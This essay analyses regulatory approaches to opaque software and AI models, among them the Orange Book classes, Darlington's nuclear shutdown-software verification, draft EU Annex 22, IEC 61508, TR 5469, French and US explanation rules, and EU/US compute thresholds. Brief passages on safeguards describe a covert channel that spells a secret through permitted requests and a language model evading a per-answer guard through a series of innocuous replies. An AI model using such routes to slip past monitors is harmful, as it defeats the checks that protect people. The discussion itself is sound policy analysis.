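The department explained the grading in a chapter called *Rationale Behind the Evaluation Classes*. When engineers add security to an existing system, the code that enforces it tends to spread through most of the system. Evaluators then have too much to analyse and can rely only on test results. No test of something as complex as a computer system can be exhaustive, so a later attack could still succeed. Such systems therefore "must fall into the lower evaluation classes".

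The reasoning closely resembles the case for failing opaque neural networks, but the penalty was milder, because a system that nobody could fully analyse could still be used even though it couldn't earn a high class. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) accompanied guidance that set a minimum class for each level of a "risk index", which rose with the gap between the most secret data on a system and the clearance of its least trusted user. Software with a low class could therefore be acceptable in an office where everyone was cleared to read everything, but not on a machine that held top-secret files and also served people with no clearance.

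### Keeping the trusted part simple

The Orange Book applied its strictest requirements only to the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that the system relies on to enforce its security rules. Everything else could be large, badly written or even hostile. Schaefer remembers researchers repeating, almost as a mantra, that a system would be secure if "the good guys" wrote the trusted part, even if an enemy wrote the rest. Designers who wanted a high class therefore tried to move as much code as possible out of the trusted part.

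Size turned out to be a poor measure of how easy that part was to analyse. Schaefer says Anderson's third requirement rested on a misconception that small programs are conceptually simple. Some companies limited the length of each module (a self-contained piece of a program), and programmers responded by ending a module early and continuing in another, which made the path through the modules harder to follow. The Orange Book therefore replaced "small enough" with "sufficiently simple organization and complexity".

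Simplicity didn't guarantee security either. IBM's VM/370 let several operating systems share one machine, and its control program was small, well structured and based on a simple model. A team from IBM and the System Development Corporation still found ways fairly quickly to take full control of it. Many of the weaknesses they used came from flaws in the design of IBM's hardware, which the control program had imitated faithfully. An inspector who compared the code with the hardware design might therefore have found nothing wrong.

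Designers also struggled to keep the trusted part simple. In 1984 Rushby complained that security kernels, the programs meant to implement Anderson's idea, tended to be large, complex and poorly structured. He proposed dividing them into components that each did one job, so that engineers could verify each one more or less separately.

### What the classes achieved and cost

Schaefer believes that companies would have resisted building secure systems without a published standard to aim for. He also reports that evaluators found technical problems in Multics and SCOMP, which the developers corrected. But the evaluations were slow. When the standard's wording was ambiguous, evaluators could take weeks to years to agree on an interpretation, and each interpretation tended to add a new requirement. By the time a product received its class, the version on sale was several releases ahead of the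 one evaluators had examined. Some companies gave up because their hardware had become obsolete in the meantime.

The classes were also all-or-nothing. A more secure version of VM/370 met the A1 requirements for structure and formal verification, but it couldn't distinguish between people using the same virtual machine. Schaefer says it would therefore have received a D. One missing feature outweighed some of the best evidence available for any system of the time, which is the usual drawback of a disqualifying criterion.

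Buyers had trouble using the classes too. Some demanded A1 for closed systems where B1 would have been enough. When the Air Force asked for B2, a procurement officer refused to allow it because only Multics qualified, and he considered that anticompetitive. Schaefer couldn't persuade most of the managers at his own center to use the products it had approved.

About twenty years later, he found essentially no commercial system in use that protected data as well as the B2 version of Multics. He blames the evaluation process for driving companies away, though he also describes secure systems as awkward to use and Multics as less popular than cheaper machines. His account is a personal memoir, so we can't tell from it how much each cause contributed. He still prefers a few fixed classes to the more flexible criteria that replaced them. But buyers mostly bought software that would have done badly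 in any evaluation, so the strictness of the review did little for their security.

### Darlington

Canadian regulators faced a similar problem in the late 1980s with a nuclear power station at Darlington, Ontario. Two independent systems could each shut down its reactors in an emergency. They were the first nuclear safety systems in Canada to use software to determine when to do so. One had about 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and the other about 13,000 lines of Pascal.

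The operator, Ontario Hydro, had already written the programs and tested them extensively. Kelly, who worked on the review for the operator, writes in *Parnas Tables* that in 1987 the regulator accepted that the software functioned but doubted its quality and the process that had produced it. Many design documents did not exist, and there was no agreed measure of when such software was good enough.

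Kurt Asmis, who directed the regulator's work on safety-critical software, explains in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software* why testing was not enough to show that a program was safe. If a reactor's containment building survives a test at 1.15 times its design pressure, engineers can expect it to survive lower pressures too. They cannot make the same inference about software, because a program can respond correctly to two nearly identical inputs and go wrong on one that lies between them.

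The regulator turned to David Parnas, a computer scientist. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe the procedure he devised:

1. Engineers wrote down exactly what each shutdown system should do, using tables.
2. A team of analysts worked through the code and made a table for each small part of the program, showing which outputs it produced from which inputs.
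3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and investigated every difference.
4. The operator presented the results to the regulator in a meeting led by an independent consultant.

In an invented example, a temperature sensor always reads 2 degrees too low. The reactor must shut down if the true temperature reaches 300 degrees, or if the sensor is faulty. The code first sets *t* to the reading plus 2. It then shuts the reactor down if *t* is greater than 300 or the sensor is faulty, and otherwise keeps it running.

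The analysts remove *t*, which exists only inside the program, and describe the output using the original inputs. Since *t* is greater than 300 exactly when the reading is greater than 298, the comparison looks like this:

| Sensor | Reading | Required output | Output of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Below 298 | Keep running | Keep running |
| Working | Exactly 298 | Shut down | Keep running |
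| Working | Above 298 | Shut down | Shut down |
| Faulty | Any | Shut down | Shut down |

These four rows cover every possible input. The second row shows that the programmer mistakenly wrote "greater than 300" instead of "at least 300". Tests with readings of 290 and 310 would both have given the right output. The analysts would then have to decide whether a mistake at only one reading, 300, was dangerous.

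Real code took far more work. In one of Kelly's samples, 34 lines of instructions needed about 21 pages of tables, and the full set filled 24 thick binders. People did almost all of it by hand, and Kelly worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year. He gives the cost as more than $18 million in one place and more than $30 million in another. Meanwhile, the station was ready to start. He estimates the interest on its construction at about $1.8 million a day, so a ten-day delay would have cost about as much as his lower figure for the whole verification.

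In 1990 the regulator granted a licence for a limited number of years. It was satisfied that the shutdown systems would work correctly and safely, but it allowed no changes to them. The programs were so hard to modify that checking even a small change might have meant repeating the entire verification. Ontario Hydro also had to redesign the software so that engineers could maintain it.

Kelly thinks all this money did not increase safety. He objects that the process gave too little attention to the computer's timing and arithmetic, and to the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. This criticism is fair because a fault in any of these could make a correct program behave wrongly. But a review can be worthwhile even if it leaves a program almost unchanged. The regulator had feared undiscovered faults, and the tables gave it reason to believe the code contained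 few.

Wassyng and colleagues conclude that the method used for the later redesign was much more effective. Engineers wrote precise requirements first, then checked the design against them and the code against the design. They also confined each likely change to one module, so that later reviewers wouldn't have to start again. The regulator could choose one slice of the finished work and follow it from requirement to code. Since the developers couldn't predict which slice it would choose, they had to do all of the work carefully. Wassyng and colleagues also conclude that verifying software only after it is written is harder than it needs to be.

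### Britain's limit on trust in complex systems

British regulators also counted complexity against a system. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), guidance for inspectors issued by what is now the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), requires operators to justify using a computer for safety at all, because a computer's complexity makes safety hard to demonstrate. If a plant needs two different safety systems and one uses a computer, the other should ideally not use one.

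The guidance also limits the reliability an operator may claim for a system. Inspectors should assume that a complex system without a strong justification will fail about once in every ten times the plant needs it. Even with the best available evidence, an operator can claim no better than one failure in 10,000, though ONR left room for a lower figure if software engineering improved. About 50,000 tests without a failure would support a claim of one failure in 10,000 with 99% confidence.

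However, a clean test record is only part of the evidence. The developer has to show that it followed good practice throughout, and an independent team has to check the finished program, preferably with different methods. If that team finds many errors, the operator must, besides having them corrected, find out whether the same weaknesses in the development process caused errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. ONR therefore treats the errors as evidence about faults nobody has found yet.

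### What carries over to neural networks

Parnas's method needs one table for what the program does and another for what it should do. In principle, analysts could make the first table for a very small neural network, with a row for each combination of active and inactive units. For most networks, nobody could write the second table. No document specifies which patterns of pixels show a tumour, and if doctors could write one, engineers could program the rules directly. The units inside a network have no written purpose either, so analysts can't break the comparison into small steps as they did at Darlington. For some aircraft controllers, engineers could write part of the second table, because they can state some of the requirements in numbers.

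Darlington's ban on changes would be easier to copy. Retraining can alter every parameter in a network, and no module confines the effects, so a reviewer who followed the Canadian regulator's reasoning would approve only the exact version under review. A reviewer could also follow the Orange Book and restrict an opaque network to uses where a hidden failure would do limited harm, and neither approach requires anyone to understand the parameters.

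The most useful precedent may be the practice of putting a small, checkable safeguard around an opaque component. Asmis describes Canadian reactors as having a complicated power-control system that can fail in many ways, and separate, fairly simple systems used only to shut the reactor down when something goes wrong. Engineers could do the same with a network that recommends insulin doses. A short program could block any dose above a limit set by the patient's doctor, and any dose when blood sugar is low. A reviewer could check that program completely without understanding why the network recommends a particular dose. The program would not stop the network from recommending too little insulin, so engineers would also have to anticipate that danger and add an alarm.

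Anderson's other requirements matter just as much here. In the 2026 breaches, the barrier around OpenAI's models was not tamper-proof, and requests from Anthropic's models did not have to pass through any barrier.

The design also works only if a simple program can recognise the hazard. When a network misses a tumour, its output looks the same as a correct report on a healthy patient, so a safeguard would have to read the scan to tell the difference. A short program can keep a chatbot from opening a file or sending an email, but it can't reliably recognise dangerous advice.

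Even a perfect guard can miss harm that builds up over several permitted actions. In Rushby's office, suppose a filing clerk in the unclassified vault records which folders people ask for. A clerk with secret clearance asks in turn for the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest folders. The guard allows every request, but the numbers, read as positions in the alphabet, spell "ENIGMA", which the filing clerk can pass to someone with no clearance. A language model could similarly help with a dangerous project through a series of answers that each look harmless to a guard that judges them one at a time.

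## Rules that exclude opaque or unpredictable models

Few current rules fail a system merely because nobody can follow how it works. Even the Orange Book only put such systems in a lower class. The rules that come closest to failing them mostly target something else, such as outputs that vary, models that change while in use, or decisions that nobody can give reasons for.

The rules treat two hypothetical systems very differently, even though both are opaque. One is a deep network with frozen parameters that takes in an image or a table of facts and always returns the same score for the same input. The other is a general-purpose language model, run by an outside company, that chooses its words partly at random.

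### Europe's draft rule for medicine factories

Companies that make medicines for the European Union have to follow its rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, published a draft addition on artificial intelligence. PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers models that learned from data and have a critical use, meaning one with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or the integrity of data. Such a model has to be

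- static, so that its parameters do not change while it is in use, and
- deterministic, so that identical inputs always give identical outputs.

Any other model "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft names generative AI and large language models among those excluded. For non-critical work, a factory may use such models if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

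A language model usually fails the second test because it calculates a probability for each possible next token and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a factory asks whether to accept a batch, and the model gives "accept" a probability of 70% and "reject" 30%, about three in ten runs will end in a rejection. But engineers can make the model always choose the most likely token, so the answer would be "accept" every time. Small rounding differences between runs can still change the answer when two tokens are almost equally likely, though careful engineering can remove those differences too. A frozen language model set up this way would be both static and deterministic, but the draft would still exclude it by name, so the exclusion is broader than its stated reason.

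The draft doesn't limit the number of parameters. A factory could use an image classifier with more than 100 million parameters to look for cracked vials, while a model with a few hundred parameters would fail if it chose at random between likely labels.

Determinism doesn't make a network readable or safe either. A deterministic network that misses a crack in one photograph will miss it every time it processes that photograph. The two tests protect the value of the evidence. If a model passed on Monday and neither it nor its inputs have changed, it will pass again on Tuesday. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, similarly describes a validated system as one still close enough to the system somebody tested for the old results to apply.

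### What an admitted model still has to show

Under the draft, opacity is a reason for extra work. While testing a model for a critical use, the factory must record which features of the data contributed to each decision. Where applicable, it should use a post-hoc method such as a heat map or SHAP, which calculates how much each input contributed to an output. Someone must review those features before the factory approves the test results. If a heat map showed that the network had rejected vials because of a reflection from the conveyor belt, the reviewer could withhold approval even if every rejected vial was cracked.

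This is a sensible use of an explanation, because a specialist uses it to look for faults before release. It can still go wrong if the explanation doesn't reflect what the network computed, as with some of the heat maps Adebayo and colleagues tested. The draft doesn't require anyone to check the explanation method itself.

The factory should also log a confidence score for each prediction, where applicable, and consider having the model output "undecided" when the score is very low. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. This requirement brings *H*(alternative) into the review, since a factory can't meet it without measuring how often its present inspectors are wrong.

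A consultant's account in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* gives some idea of which of these checks would do the most good. A drug company had built an AI tool that rated how serious each manufacturing deviation was. Quality staff approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. When the company later sorted several months of ratings by factory, it found that one site's deviations had always been rated low or medium, although some should have been high. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find familiar words such as "sterile", it rated the deviation low or medium.

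A list of the words that influenced the tool might have made a careful reviewer suspicious. But the draft also tells factories to divide their test data into relevant subgroups, such as geographical site. Approving outputs one at a time did not expose the problem, but separate behavioural testing at the packaging site would have, even if nobody knew which words the tool relied on.

### The move to relax the exclusion

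The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. By February 2026, the European Medicines Agency had counted about 1,300 comments and expected to publish a final text by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). At a meeting that month, industry associations asked for a more flexible approach that might allow language models even in critical uses, provided there was a robust framework for managing the risks. The regulators replied that they had no position yet and were listening.

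The drafters had finished reviewing the comments by April, and many commenters opposed a categorical ban on any named technology, according to Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*. In a May interview, Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's working group of inspectors, said the drafters were considering whether to stop asking if a model is deterministic and instead ask how it affects patients and products, and how a factory can reduce the risk.

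The agency then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence in public on the first day, and the drafters discussed it in private on the second. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions, which were mainly about guardrails, meaning controls placed around a model to catch or contain its mistakes. The agency asked how reliably guardrails can detect invented data, what evidence would justify relying on them, and how to keep them working after a supplier updates the model. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. If there are, an exclusion would remain, but it would depend on the decision rather than the type of model.

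The questions and the workshop did not settle the matter. Drapeau found no final version of the annex in the EU's published rules on 11 August, and says the inspectors planned to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of the year. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft. The exclusion of language models is therefore still a proposal, which the drafters are reconsidering, and no factory has had to comply with it yet.

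Deleting the sentence about language models would not be enough to admit them. Drapeau, who writes for the industry and thinks people worry too much about random outputs, identifies four other parts of the draft that such a model would have trouble meeting:

1. The factory has to show that its test cases played no part in training. It can't show this for a model whose supplier collected text from much of the web and keeps the details private.
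2. A language model can write a convincing account of why it gave an answer, but that account is only more output and may not describe the computation.
3. The probability of a token is not the probability that a statement is true, so the model may never report that it is undecided when it should.
4. The supplier may change the model on its own schedule, and the factory may not be able to see that it has done so.

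Only the second of these is strictly about opacity. The first is about secrecy, which the supplier could reduce by sharing its training data. A factory could solve the fourth by downloading an open model and running a fixed copy on its own machines. If the factory trained its own narrow network, it would mostly avoid the first and fourth problems, but the network could be just as hard to interpret.

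### Functional safety and its four levels

A factory press may have a sensor that stops it when a hand comes too close. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such controls working correctly, and the general standard for it is IEC 61508. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A function that has to reduce risk more is given a higher level and must have a lower failure rate.

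| Level | Failures allowed when something occasionally calls on the function | Dangerous failures allowed in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours |

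About 300 realistic tests without a failure would support SIL 2 for a function that works only on demand, by the rule of three, but a function in continuous use would have to run for about 342 years without a failure. Engineers can use component data to calculate how often hardware will wear out, but they have no such data for mistakes in a new program. Part 3 of the standard, on software, therefore lists development techniques and whether it recommends them at each level.

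According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against AI above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. The post lists excessive complexity among the main objections to AI in functional safety.

The entry is narrower than that summary suggests. The row, called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", is listed among techniques for designing a program to cope with faults while running. It covers using AI to predict or correct faults in a system, and the accompanying description concerns rules that engineers derive from a specification. The row neither recommends against nor approves a network that finds a hand near a press in camera images, because that is a different use. The edition came out two years before deep networks began to win image-recognition contests, so it is not surprising that the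 row was not written with them in mind.

"Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban. At SIL 2 and above, a developer can still use AI fault correction if they justify the choice during safety planning and the assessor agrees.

The rest of the standard is the harder obstacle for the camera network, because it calls for developers to write down what the software must do and then verify the code against that description. Nobody can write down every pattern of pixels that shows a hand, for the same reason that Parnas's tables would not work for tumours.

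### Classes that depend on available methods

Committees from the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, addressed this gap in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reprints it unchanged. The report explains that the parameters of complex models such as neural networks are often "too complex to be understood, analysed and verified". It does not conclude that such models should fail. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

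- Class I: developers can build and review it under existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can add other methods that show it has the properties safety requires.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows of additional methods that would close the gap.

A single product can have parts in different classes. The ordinary code that carries out a network's arithmetic may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. If engineers can analyse and verify the trained parameters, however, they may be able to treat the model as Class I.

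The report combines these classes with usage levels, which depend on what the AI does. At level A1, the AI can make automatic decisions within a safety system. At A2, it only supports the system, for instance by diagnosing faults. Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use only during development. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, engineers have separated the two so that the AI cannot affect the safety function.

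The report's table gives no route to approval for Class III technology at levels A1 to C, because no suitable methods were known when the report was published. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class. Suppose the camera network only tells a robot arm to slow down when people are nearby, and a separate light barrier cuts the power if anyone reaches in. Engineers can use the network even if it is Class III, as long as it can't interfere with the barrier. Canada's reactors use the same arrangement, with simple shutdown systems alongside complicated controls.

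At levels A1 to C, the report also allows a model to learn only during development, so the model stays fixed in use. The report permits continued learning only at level D.

Two specialists at a German institute for occupational safety criticised the scheme while it was still in draft. In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, they object that it classifies a technology by whether it complies with present or future standards, rather than by any of its features. Because the standards had barely considered AI, they thought this was a poor way to measure AI's risks. They preferred the draft report's later discussion of specific properties, such as how far people can explain a system.

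They are right that the classes don't measure risk. A network that dims the lights in a corridor and one that stops a train could both be Class III. But the approach suits anyone who thinks opacity should count against a system only while it leaves a gap in the evidence. If somebody invents a reliable way to verify camera networks, those networks move from Class III to Class II, even if their parameters stay the same. The delay that the House of Lords committee proposed was temporary in much the same way.

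TR 5469 contains only advice, not requirements. ISO and IEC committees have been turning it into a technical specification, TS 22440, with three planned parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. IEC 61508 is also under revision, but KAN's article reported that the revisers had made no plans to cover AI. A rule on which opaque models may perform a safety function is therefore more likely to appear in TS 22440 than in IEC 61508.

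### The French rule on algorithms that revise themselves

Rules about decisions on individual people have a different purpose, since the person affected may have a right to reasons even if the decision was accurate. In 2018 the French parliament passed a law that allowed public bodies to make some decisions about individuals entirely by algorithm. Senators challenged the law's constitutionality before the Constitutional Council. They argued, in part, that a self-learning algorithm could apply rules that officials had not written and could not know in advance.

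The Council upheld the law in its decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018 only because of the law's safeguards. Officials must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. If they can't describe how it works without revealing a protected secret, they may not use it as the only basis for a decision. People can appeal to an official, who may not rely on the algorithm alone. The algorithm also may not process sensitive data, such as a person's health or religion.

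The Council also required the public body to understand the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to each person, in detail and in intelligible terms, how the algorithm was applied to them. The Council therefore concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval cannot be the sole basis of an individual decision.

French public bodies may not let a model that revises itself make decisions in which no person takes part. This rule is a binding criterion for disqualifying a model, but a narrow one. An agency can still use machine learning if, for example, it retrains a model every year and tests and approves each new version before use, because the model is then not revising itself.

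The deep network with frozen parameters therefore satisfies the part of the decision that people usually quote, but the duty to explain could still rule it out. French rules entitle a person to learn, on request, which criteria the algorithm applied to their case and, where relevant, how much weight each had. An agency can read this information from a points table, but for a deep network it would need a post-hoc explanation. The Council did not say whether an explanation that only approximates the model would be detailed enough.

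If the outside company updates its language model without telling the agency, the rules behind the decisions change without the agency's approval. The agency has then lost the control that the Council required, even though the model hasn't literally revised itself.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires those reasons to be specific. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders must give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

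A points system makes it easy for a lender to identify the main reasons for a rejection. Suppose applicants who only just qualify average 30 points for payment history, 20 for income and 16 for time in their job. A rejected applicant scores 5, 10 and 15. The shortfalls are 25, 10 and 1, so the lender gives payment history and income as the reasons. The commentary accepts this method.

A deep network has no separate points to compare. Imagine one that refuses an applicant only if she has both high debt and a short time in her job. SHAP works out the contribution of each fact by adding the facts one at a time, in every possible order, to a reference applicant who would have been approved:

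- If the reference applicant has low debt and a long time in the job, adding the high debt first changes nothing and the short job then causes the refusal. In the opposite order, the debt causes it. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each fact half the blame.
- If the reference applicant already has high debt, only the job is different, so it gets all the blame.

The same refusal by a network can therefore have one principal reason or two, depending on which comparison group the lender chooses. The commentary also lets a lender with a points system choose between comparison groups, but anyone can check that system's arithmetic. With a large network, the lender has to trust a method that only estimates what the network did.

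In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, applied these duties to complex algorithms in its Circular 2022-03. It concluded that lenders may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In a footnote, the Bureau warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

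The circular comes very close to disqualifying a model for opacity, but it created no new duty. It is guidance, which the bureau can cancel without changing the law, and in May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. Lenders must give the same specific reasons with or without the circular. Without it, a lender could more easily argue that an approximate explanation is enough, and a court would have to decide that by reading the Act and Regulation B.

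The American duty to explain has no exemption for complicated models. But it is narrower than a safety rule, since it applies only when a lender turns someone down or offers worse terms. If a network wrongly approves a loan that ruins the borrower, nobody has to explain the approval.

### Two opaque systems under five rules

The table applies each rule to the two systems. Where a rule doesn't settle the answer, the entry gives the likeliest reading.

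| Rule | What counts against a system | Frozen deep network | Language model from an outside supplier | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22, critical uses | Varying output, learning in use, or being generative AI | Admitted if it passes the tests and reviewers accept its features | Excluded | Draft, under reconsideration |
| IEC 61508-3, entry on AI | Correcting faults by AI at SIL 2 or above | Not covered if it does another job | Not covered if it does another job | Published in 2010; assessor can accept exceptions |
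| TR 5469, levels A1 to C | No known way to show the properties safety requires | Class II or III, depending on the task | Probably Class III | Advisory |
| French decision 2018-765 DC | Revising its own rules unsupervised, or no detailed explanation | Passes on revision, doubtful on explanation | Fails if the supplier can change it without approval | Binding on public bodies |
| US credit law | No specific and accurate reasons for a refusal | Allowed if the lender can verify the reasons | Allowed on the same terms, which are harder to meet | Act and regulation in force |

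None of the rules depends on the number of parameters, and none excludes the deep network outright. The network does worst under rules that require someone to explain an individual decision or prove a safety property, which are also the only rules where its opacity matters. The language model does worse than the deep network, but much of that is because its outputs are random and it depends on a supplier. A factory or agency could remove both problems by running a fixed copy without random sampling, though the model would remain just as opaque.

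### Whether such rules keep out safer tools

The most common complaint about Annex 22 is that it excludes models by type, regardless of how well they do the job. If a language model caught more contaminated batches than tired inspectors do, excluding it would leave patients worse off. In terms of the first section's comparison, the rule treats *H*(hidden) as large and leaves out *H*(alternative).

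Defenders of the rule can answer that nobody has shown such a benefit. According to Drapeau, most companies have never measured the error rate of the people they want to replace, so they could not show that a model was better even if it were. The exclusion also lets companies use language models in non-critical work, where they could collect some of the missing evidence. This is a good argument for a temporary exclusion but a poor one for keeping the rule after a company has produced a fair comparison, and the draft has no procedure for submitting such a comparison.

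Another complaint is about the property the drafters chose. Drapeau points out that medicine factories already depend on people, who give different answers on different days, and that the industry deals with this by training staff, monitoring them and making named individuals accountable. Variation can even be useful. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer about a difficult batch in 30% of runs. If a factory runs it three times, the chance that the answers disagree is

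1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³ = 0.63

so in 63% of such cases the factory would get a warning and could send the batch to a person. A deterministic model would give the same answer three times, right or wrong. Repetition doesn't help if the varying model is wrong every time, however, and a reviewer needs more test runs to measure a system whose answers move.

Drapeau himself thinks the larger problem is the combination of random outputs with unknown training data, unreliable confidence, limited ability to trace an answer and changes by the supplier. He would have companies qualify each person to use a specific version of a system for a specific task, and repeat the qualification whenever any of these changes. He suggests testing whether the person can spot an invented reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. This would be stricter than asking staff to "review carefully", though he concedes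 that reviewers tend to trust automated output and may be unable to see how it was produced. Clinicians in Jabbour's trial followed biased predictions, which is a reason to insist on the test and to expect some people to fail it.

This argument has come up less in functional safety, perhaps because engineers there can keep an opaque component and assign the safety function to another one. For example, if a light barrier protects people from a robot arm, engineers can keep the neural network that processes the arm's camera images. Inspectors of finished medicines often can't separate the two in this way, because the decision to release a batch is itself the safety function.

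### Whether they produce hollow explanations

If a rule requires explanations, companies may satisfy it with documents that don't describe the model. A lender can run SHAP, pick the two largest numbers and send a letter that looks specific. A factory can file a heat map for every vial. If nobody checks these explanations against the model, the rule makes an opaque system look transparent, which may be worse than leaving it visibly opaque.

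Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring lenders to test the explanations they give. The lender could change the factor it named, leave everything else alone and see whether the network now approves the loan. If removing the debt from the application makes no difference, debt was probably not a principal reason, or not by itself. For a language model, the lender would run both versions many times and compare how often each is refused. An outside auditor could also do this test, because it requires only the ability to run the model. The test can mislead if the changed application is unrealistic, such as one with a high income but no employer, and it covers only one decision at a time. But the circular's footnote asked lenders to validate their explanations without saying how, and this test would give them a way to start.

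The alternative is to ask for an explanation only where a readable method exists. Canada's Drug Agency has taken roughly this approach to evidence that manufacturers produce with AI, often by extracting facts from patient records. Mondaq's *AI-Generated RWE* reports that, under the agency's guidance, explainable methods that don't use AI should remain the main approach wherever they can give robust results, and manufacturers must justify using AI instead. This is close to Rudin's mandate, but it states a preference and doesn't fail any model. It also avoids hollow explanations where they are least necessary, because a manufacturer that uses a good readable method has no opaque model to explain.

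## Rules that use size or opacity to set the depth of review

Most regulators that consider a model's size or opacity do so to decide how closely to examine it. A large or opaque model faces extra tests, reports or restrictions, but it can still pass.

### Thresholds for size

The EU's AI Act is the best-known law that mentions parameters. The European Commission cites recital 98 of the Act's preamble, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, can do a wide range of tasks. The Act calls such models general-purpose. Their developers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

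The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) replace the billion parameters with a measure that also reflects the amount of training data. The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. For a transformer, the usual estimate is

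operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to run the network (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

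By the same formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission compared its threshold with eight real models, which had between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in 2025 that the research institute Epoch AI had found at least 201 models trained with enough computation to meet the threshold.

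The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer has heavier duties and must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

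The Commission can also put a model in this group even if it falls below 10²⁵. Annex XIII of the Act lists what officials must consider, starting with the number of parameters, followed by the training data and the amount of computation (Mishcon de Reya, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). A high parameter count is not enough by itself, because officials must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

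California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The version New York's legislature originally passed applied only if the computation also cost more than $100 million, but amendments in 2026 brought the law close to California's.

| Rule | Operations in training | Other conditions | Main duties |
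|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | More than 10²³ | Generates language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ | None, but the developer can contest the result | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Heaviest duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Public reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days, a published safety framework |
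| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Same revenue limit for the heaviest duties | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |

Llama 3.1 405B is above both European thresholds and below both American ones. Its parameters are equally hard to read in Brussels and Sacramento.

### What the thresholds measure

European lawmakers wrote in the preamble, which the European Commission's *Recital 111* reproduces, that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the systemic risk that comes with them. They don't mention whether anyone can understand the model. The Commission's guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and justify using it mainly on the grounds that developers can estimate it fairly easily.

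The Commission's own examples show the difference between capability and opacity. A network trained with 10²⁴ operations to play chess or to transcribe speech is outside the rules for general-purpose models because it can do little else, but it could be as opaque as a chatbot.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can then contest the presumption by arguing that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. Understanding every step of a very capable model would give its developer no obvious way to escape the extra duties.

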